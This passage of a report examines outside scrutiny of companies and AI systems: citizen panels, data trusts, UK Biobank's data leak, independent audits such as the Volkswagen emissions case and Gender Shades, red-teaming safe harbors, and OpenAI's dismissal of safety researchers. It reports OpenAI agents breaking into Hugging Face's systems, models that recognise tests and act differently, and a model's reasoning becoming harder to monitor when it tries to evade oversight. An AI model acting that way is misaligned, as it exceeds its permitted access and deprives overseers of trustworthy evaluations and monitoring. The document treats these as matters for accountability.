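In 2012 researchers gave a ten-question test on another measure to four groups in an online experiment. They concluded, according to Democracy Fund, that the panels give voters accurate and useful information. Gastil (2014) argues in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* that readers can use what they learn to choose independently, instead of just following the panel's cue.

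These results fit the view that a panel can inform people's judgment without replacing it, but they do not rule out deference. A reader might learn several facts from the statement and still copy the panel's majority. A better test would show one group only the panel's findings and another only its verdict. If the verdict moved as many votes as the findings, Lafont would have good reason to worry about deference.

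However, voters do not seem eager to defer to such panels. Mar and Gastil (2021) ran survey experiments on them in three American states. On average, respondents were unsure about the panels or leaned toward distrust, according to the abstract on The Living Library. People of color, poorer people and younger people trusted them more. Telling respondents how the panels worked did not increase trust, and one result suggested that hearing about balanced testimony reduced it. These findings are a problem for MacKenzie and Warren, because a proxy is of little use to people who don't trust it, and the features that should earn trust did not do so. But a distrustful voter can still learn from a panel's statement if it contains facts and arguments she can check.

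Gastil helped develop the theory as well as test it. In *Building a More Informed Electorate*, Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015) thank the state commission that convenes the panels for comments on their design and analysis. These ties do not seem to have stopped him from publishing the unflattering survey results, but it would be useful for researchers without such ties to repeat the experiments.

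Oregon's panels also have an easier subject than a panel on a frontier AI model would. Anyone can read a ballot measure, but jurors who wanted to know what a model can do would have to rely on its developer or the few evaluators with access. If those sources misinformed the jurors, voters who had good reasons to trust the panel could end up misinformed too.

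## Data trusts

The jurors in Manchester and Coventry had to rely on witnesses chosen by others for facts about AI. A data trust could give people their own evidence, because its trustees could let an auditor use members' data to study how an AI system had treated those members. People have tried most of these steps separately, but apparently never under trustees with a legal duty of loyalty.

### A duty of loyalty

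In an ordinary trust, a mother might hand a house to trustees, who become its legal owners but must manage it for her children. They may not profit from it without permission or let other interests influence them, and the children can sue them if they do. A company that holds its customers' data usually owes those customers much less, because its directors answer mainly to the company.

Data does not fit easily into a traditional trust, in which trustees manage property for others, because English law does not generally treat information as property. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes that trustees instead exercise people's rights over their data, with a duty of "undivided loyalty" to those people. British and EU law already gives people such rights, including the right to a copy of their data, but few have the time or knowledge to use them against a large company.

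Other proposals use the term "data trust" differently. In 2017 Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti reviewed the British AI industry for the government and recommended data trusts to help AI developers get data from the organizations that held it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Review calls for 'data trusts' to help grow artificial intelligence*, the two sides had been negotiating terms case by case. Hall and Pesenti wanted a reusable framework for these deals, not a legal trust, and the people the data described were not parties to it.

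The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". It ran three government-funded pilots from December 2018 to March 2019. According to Pinsent Masons, the pilots covered sharing wildlife recordings to fight illegal trade, reducing food waste, and using energy and parking data in the London borough of Greenwich. None was meant to help people examine an AI system that had made decisions about them.

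Delacroix and Lawrence wanted people to be able to choose among trusts with different aims, so that someone keen on medical research could join a different trust from someone who cared most about privacy. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), which promotes their approach, calls it a way for individuals to "pool the data rights created by current legislation".

### From one rejected applicant to an audit

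A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool cannot tell from her own case whether the tool discriminates. If enough applicants pooled their records, an auditor could find out. Gig drivers have come closest to trying this.

| Step | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| People who have dealt with the same AI system ask one body to act for them | Yes, Uber and Ola drivers, through a union and a campaign group |
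| That body helps them demand their data and an explanation of automated decisions | Yes, and a Dutch appeals court ordered both companies to disclose more in 2023 |
| Outside researchers analyze the pooled records and publish what they find | Yes, for British Uber drivers |
| Trustees with a duty of loyalty control access, and bargain or sue for all members | Apparently not, for scrutiny of AI |

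In 2025, researchers at Oxford University and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange published an analysis of 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. They found that Uber's typical share of a fare had risen from 25% to 29% after it began using a new algorithm to set pay. Uber said it did not recognize the figures. The drivers were volunteers and may not have been representative, but the researchers did not need Uber's permission to study them.

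A trust for job applicants would need many members. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of the men and 40% of the women in a trust. If the trust has 100 of each, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 16% of the time even if the tool treated men and women alike. With 400 of each, it would occur less than 1% of the time. Adding members would not correct a skewed membership, though. If rejected women are more likely to join than rejected men, the records could show a gap where none exists.

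Another obstacle is that the EU's Data Governance Act does not settle what trustees may do on a member's behalf. An early draft stated that people could not delegate their data rights to a cooperative. The final text states only that they cannot waive those rights, which leaves more room for a trust. Vetted researchers can request platform data under the Digital Services Act without asking users to delegate their rights, but that law does not cover employers or lenders.

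### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

The best-known proposal for a data trust came from Sidewalk Labs, a company that wanted to collect the data. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public development agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan Quayside, a 12-acre lakeside district. The plans included sensors to help manage traffic, energy and waste.

A year later, Sidewalk Labs proposed a "civic data trust" for what it called urban data, meaning data collected in streets, parks, other places open to the public and parts of some buildings. Any organization that wanted to collect or use such data, including Sidewalk Labs, would first have to describe the benefits and the privacy risks. The trust could then approve or refuse the plan. It would not control data that people gave directly to a company, such as through an app.

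By the time Sidewalk Labs published its full plan in June 2019, it had renamed the body the Urban Data Trust and acknowledged that the body would not legally be a trust. Residents would therefore not have been owed the undivided loyalty that trustees owe beneficiaries. Even so, the AI company Element AI used the Sidewalk plan as an example in a white paper on data trusts.

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser to Sidewalk Labs in October 2018. She had wanted everyone who collected data at Quayside to remove identifying details immediately. Sidewalk Labs was willing to do so itself but would not guarantee that other companies would.

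Other critics, including the campaigner Bianca Wylie, objected that people debating who should look after the data were taking its collection for granted. People crossing a public square cannot opt out of its sensors the way they can delete an app they dislike. The trust's approval would have made the collection look legitimate even though no passerby had agreed to it. The company had also designed the body that would judge its own requests, before elected governments had decided what rules they wanted.

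In its favor, the trust could have refused a project before anyone installed a sensor, a power that few cities give to an independent body. But in October 2019 Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the Urban Data Trust and leave data governance to public authorities, so nobody learned whether the trust would have refused the company that created it. In May 2020 the company abandoned the whole project, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

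### How UK Biobank lets researchers in

UK Biobank looks after the health records, genetic sequences and lifestyle survey answers of 500,000 volunteers, whom it recruited between 2006 and 2010. Scientists use the data to study disease and train AI models.

Because the organisation is a charity, its trustees have a duty to advance health research in the public interest. This differs from a duty of loyalty to the volunteers, although the two duties often lead to the same decision. Volunteers agreed that researchers anywhere, in universities or industry, could use their data on the same terms. A volunteer who objects only to use by insurers cannot exclude insurers and stay in the study.

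UK Biobank (2026) describes its approval process in a report by its oversight committee. An institution must have a record of legitimate health research and be based in a country not under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background and employer. The applicants explain what they want to study and why it is in the public interest. Some applications go to an ethics committee or a group of participants for comment. The institution then signs a contract that forbids it to share the data. It must publish its findings, and UK Biobank compares them with the approved plan.

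People have disagreed about what counts as research in the public interest. In 2023 the *Observer* reported that UK Biobank had shared data with companies in the insurance business after assuring the public that insurers would not receive it. UK Biobank replied that the assurance concerned identifiable people and that these companies were doing health research. Anonymity may protect the volunteers, but a company could still use half a million anonymous records to build a model that predicts illness, then apply it to customers who never joined the study.

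A year later, activists secretly filmed members of a group that promotes racist pseudoscience discussing UK Biobank data, according to a *Guardian* story carried by Magzter. UK Biobank concluded that the group was most likely using published summary statistics. If so, better vetting would not have stopped the group, because anyone can download those statistics.

### Health records for sale

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found three listings that appeared to contain individual records. One advertised data on all 500,000 participants. The records carried no names or addresses. UK Biobank believes nobody bought them, but its account relies heavily on what the Chinese institutions told it, and it could verify little independently.

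In two of the cases, the hospitals involved reported that the seller had never been an approved researcher and had used an approved researcher's account. UK Biobank's online platform blocked downloads of the original files but let users export their own results, and nobody checked whether those results contained individual records. The sellers apparently altered the data and exported it as results.

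In March, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had already observed that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody had independently assessed whether it met the usual standards for secure research. UK Biobank knew this too. It was buying an automated checking system because manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff, and it expected to have the system in 2027.

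Much of the data had left UK Biobank's control long before. Until 2024 it let approved researchers download records, and about 1,500 institutions did so lawfully. About 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted the data when their contracts ended. Some researchers have also accidentally posted records online with their computer code. After the *Guardian* reported this in March, Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified".

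The oversight committee that investigated the listings was not very independent. All five members already had roles at UK Biobank, and one chaired the committee responsible for access. UK Biobank's lawyer was the oversight committee's secretary. Two committee members and an outside risk expert interviewed seven executives and two participants in a single day. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* objects that the review left out more than 500 cases in which participants' data had appeared online. The committee's report discusses accidental posting but gives no total.

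A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the report struck the right balance between security and research. The report is also more candid than readers might expect given who wrote it. It gives a count of 700 institutions that outsiders could not have made, and medConfidential now uses that figure against UK Biobank.

### What participants could do

UK Biobank emailed the first participants on April 28, two weeks after the tip-off and five days after the UK government (2026) told Parliament. Participants could ask questions at a webinar, and an advisory group of participants met several times, according to UK Biobank. Participants could not vote on the response or replace the trustees.

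As individuals, participants could only withdraw. Their options ranged from ending further contact to having UK Biobank delete their data and samples. By May 22, UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals among the roughly 425,000 people it could contact, or about one in 2,700. Earlier news coverage of access by insurers had led to 31 withdrawals, and coverage of access by Chinese researchers had led to 166.

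UK Biobank calls these numbers low, and many participants may still trust it. But a participant could be angry and still see no point in leaving, because withdrawal cannot recall a copy that a stranger already has. It also removes their data from research they may still support. AI models pose a similar difficulty. The oversight committee warns that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce them when prompted.

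The government had more leverage. At its request, UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on April 23, which interrupted work around the world. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that by October 22 an outside security firm had approved the platform and UK Biobank was waiting for permission to reopen it. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, an earlier notice to researchers, promised access only to institutions that had met their obligations, including those on deleting data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) lists a staged reopening on the agenda for a users' meeting on December 16.

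### Why data trusts have done so little

Data trusts have had hardly any effect on scrutiny of AI, partly because their members can pool only the data they can obtain. A job applicant has a right to her own records but not to the hiring tool's code. Chatbot users could not learn the results of a company's internal safety tests, however many pooled their data. Trusts are therefore better suited to examining systems that make decisions about people, such as in hiring or lending, than to assessing the dangers of unreleased models.

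Money is another obstacle. Trustees need lawyers and secure computers, and they take on a serious legal duty. If they sell access to the data, they come to depend on buyers they should be ready to refuse. If members pay, the people most affected by benefits and hiring systems may be unable to afford it. The name is also a problem. The Open Data Institute's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* notes that people in this field use the same term for different approaches, so the public may learn little from a promise to create a "data trust" about whom the trustees would serve.

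Defenders of bottom-up trusts can fairly answer that neither Toronto nor UK Biobank tested their idea, because in both cases an organization set the terms and the public could only respond. The Data Trusts Initiative also presents trusts as a complement to regulation, so their inability to inspect a frontier model is not an objection to them. But after seven years, supporters need a working example to show that enough people would join and that someone would pay.

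Delacroix and Lawrence want trustees who could bargain for ordinary people, and UK Biobank's dealings with the National Health Service offer some support for the idea. In 2025, well before the listings appeared, UK Biobank agreed with NHS England and the government not to put family doctors' records on its platform until it could check what researchers took out. The volunteers' existing data had no such protection. However, NHS England still had records that UK Biobank wanted, whereas a new trust would often be bargaining with a company that already held its members' data.

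## Investigations that did not ask permission

Trustees of a data trust would have to ask someone for much of their evidence, as METR asks Anthropic and vetted researchers ask TikTok. Other investigators test products that anyone can buy, then publish what they find. They can find problems that official checks miss. Official tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars missed a fraud for years. Outsiders found the first evidence of it, but they needed officials to prove it.

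### Volkswagen on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars sold in the United States. The council was hoping to prove that diesels could be clean, not looking for fraud. It knew that European diesels polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory, but American ones had to meet stricter limits.

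Regulators tested cars indoors, on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. The engineers instead loaded a portable analyzer into each car, connected it to the exhaust pipe and drove through city traffic, on highways and up hills in California. They also drove one car nearly 2,500 miles, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. California's pollution regulator, the Air Resources Board, let them use its laboratory for comparison, and both Volkswagens met the limit there.

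Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that two of three diesel cars exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog, and the limit was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times as much, or roughly 1 to 2.5 grams per mile, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so neither diesel engines as such nor a faulty analyzer could easily explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

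The engineers published their readings in May 2014 but did not accuse anyone of cheating. The Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. When California's staff tested updated cars in 2015, the cars still polluted far too much on the road, and the regulators warned that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels for sale. That September, the company admitted that its software detected official tests from clues such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

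The engineers could not have made Volkswagen explain anything. The regulators could, but they had little reason to until someone tested the cars in a way the software did not detect. The European Union has since added road tests, the method the engineers used, to its approval process. Testing AI products through ordinary use would be useful too, because some models can recognize a test but are less likely to do so when people use the product normally.

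### Naming the companies

Volkswagen's case led to prosecutions, but companies sometimes respond to bad publicity alone. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. Existing collections of test photos contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so a product could score well overall and still do badly on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labeled each by gender and skin type. They compared the products' error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

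The three products each misclassified at most 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent each company its results before publishing.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions by August 2018. The researchers also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered.

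| Company | Named in the 2018 study? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0% |

Among the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the photos, Microsoft's errors fell from about 56 to four. But Amazon's product did about as badly in 2018 as the two worst products had done in 2017.

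This is good evidence that naming companies helped, though weaker than it first looks. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the study cannot show whether they had improved. The named companies also knew what kind of photos the researchers used, and may have improved more on those than on the faces their customers would upload. But all three fixed the same neglected problem within months of hearing about it, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

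Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a police photo. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, studied matching in December 2019 with 189 algorithms and many more photos than two academics could collect. It found that most of the algorithms also made more mistakes with some racial groups than with others. However, developers had submitted those algorithms voluntarily, and Amazon had not taken part. The academics' test was much smaller, but they could run it on Amazon's product without Amazon's agreement.

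### Testing today's chatbots

Outsiders now test chatbots in much the same way. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists from 22 public broadcasters to judge about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. Broadcasters have an interest in the result because chatbots compete with them for readers. The companies have also replaced the models since the test. But few other organizations could have had professional journalists check answers in 14 languages.

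The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to OpenAI's model 20 times each. In *Fake Friend* (2025) it classed 53% of the 1,200 answers as harmful. It sent the prompts through OpenAI's interface for software developers, so the figure may not match what a teenager would see in the ChatGPT app.

At the end of 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. In January 2026 the same group published an estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 from some 4.6 million images. The figure for children depends on about 100 images in that sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The group did not examine the prompts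 or original photos, so it could not tell how many of the people had consented.

This estimate appeared after X had restricted the feature and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, so it prompted neither step. But people could use it to see roughly how large the problem had been without relying on X's word.

### Blocked accounts and forbidden tests

Companies can make this kind of work difficult. Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory wanted to know how political advertisers targeted people on Facebook. Facebook's public ad archive did not show this, so thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they saw them. In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle, the tool it later closed to everyone.

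Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, as a 2019 order from the Federal Trade Commission required. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, it had good reason to be wary of outside software. But Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. A senior official at the Commission wrote to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, so the government had not required the ban and Facebook was responsible for it.

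Terms of service create a similar risk for people who test AI. They often forbid users to bypass safeguards or collect data automatically, and a serious test may require both. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of movie stills. An American judge ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms to study discrimination is not in itself a federal computer crime, but a company can still close a researcher's account or sue. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it had collected posts. A judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. A small research team might not be able to afford to defend itself in such a lawsuit, even if it would win.

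*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its products in good faith, protect users' privacy and report dangerous flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbor, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for such tests.

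Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and that companies should explain suspensions and hear appeals. Vouching would bring back some of the gatekeeping that outside researchers hope to avoid, but at least the company whose product they were testing would not be the gatekeeper.

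A voluntary promise is also easy to withdraw. In 2024, supporters of AI research asked for an exemption from an American copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because an exemption would not have changed the main obstacles, which were account suspensions and terms of service. Only companies or legislators can remove those obstacles.

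### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Some evidence about AI companies can come only from their employees. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. In a letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that OpenAI might have limited METR's investigation. Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

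Around the end of September, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, repeated a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organization.

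OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the details. It also did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

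Korbak did make that link. He said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

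In a later report, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group separate from METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

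Outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and they leave little evidence for either side. OpenAI had good reason to worry about security, since the same newspaper reports that police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. But if the company had a strong case, it could have presented the evidence to the researchers in writing, or to an independent arbiter, without publishing any secrets.

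The dismissals may affect METR's work even if they were justified. An evaluator learns a lot from employees who volunteer information it did not know to ask for, and the three researchers wrote that their colleagues were now afraid to speak. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and whether it had fired others for raising concerns. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast. OpenAI had left those warnings out of its earlier answer to Congress, so the lawmakers learned of them from the press. On the same day,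 OpenAI said it had run its new monitors on records of the breach, and they had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That test had the benefit of hindsight, but it suggests that better monitoring could have helped.

Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That slightly overstates their control, because Hugging Face published its own account of the breach.

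### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and building a dangerous AI model may be legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public.

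California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not be protected. If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

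That rule would make a company give a court reasons it had refused to give the public. But the law covers reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and METR and Redwood are neither. The law would therefore probably not help an OpenAI employee who told METR about a danger without permission, though METR might understand the danger better than a state lawyer would.

In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen its proposals for a national law. California, New York and Illinois have passed rules on reporting incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These rules give officials another source of information, but if a company doesn't report an incident, an employee may be the only person who can tell officials about it.

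### When outsiders and leaks mislead

The West Virginia engineers could test a Volkswagen because the company sold it to the public. Outsiders can't do the same with an AI model that its developer uses only in-house. Leaks can reveal something about such models, but often lack the context a reader needs.

In 2021 the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen gave regulators and *The Wall Street Journal* thousands of internal documents. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that it had asked this only of girls who had reported such feelings. If, hypothetically, a third of girls had reported them, the result would apply to about 11% of all girls, and many people who heard "32%" would have overestimated the problem threefold. The documents were still valuable because Facebook had not published this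 research and had to explain it once they became public.

A similar dispute arose in September 2026 over OpenAI's Astra model. Press reports suggested that OpenAI might have deliberately made the model's outputs less visible to improve its abilities, which the company has not confirmed. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" and worried that it could set off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. His worry is reasonable, since a rival that believed the story might copy a method that OpenAI never used. But The Next Web had also reported at launch that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight, so there was a real problem behind the rumor. Someone with access to the model and its training records, and the freedom to publish, could find out how much of the rumor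 was true.
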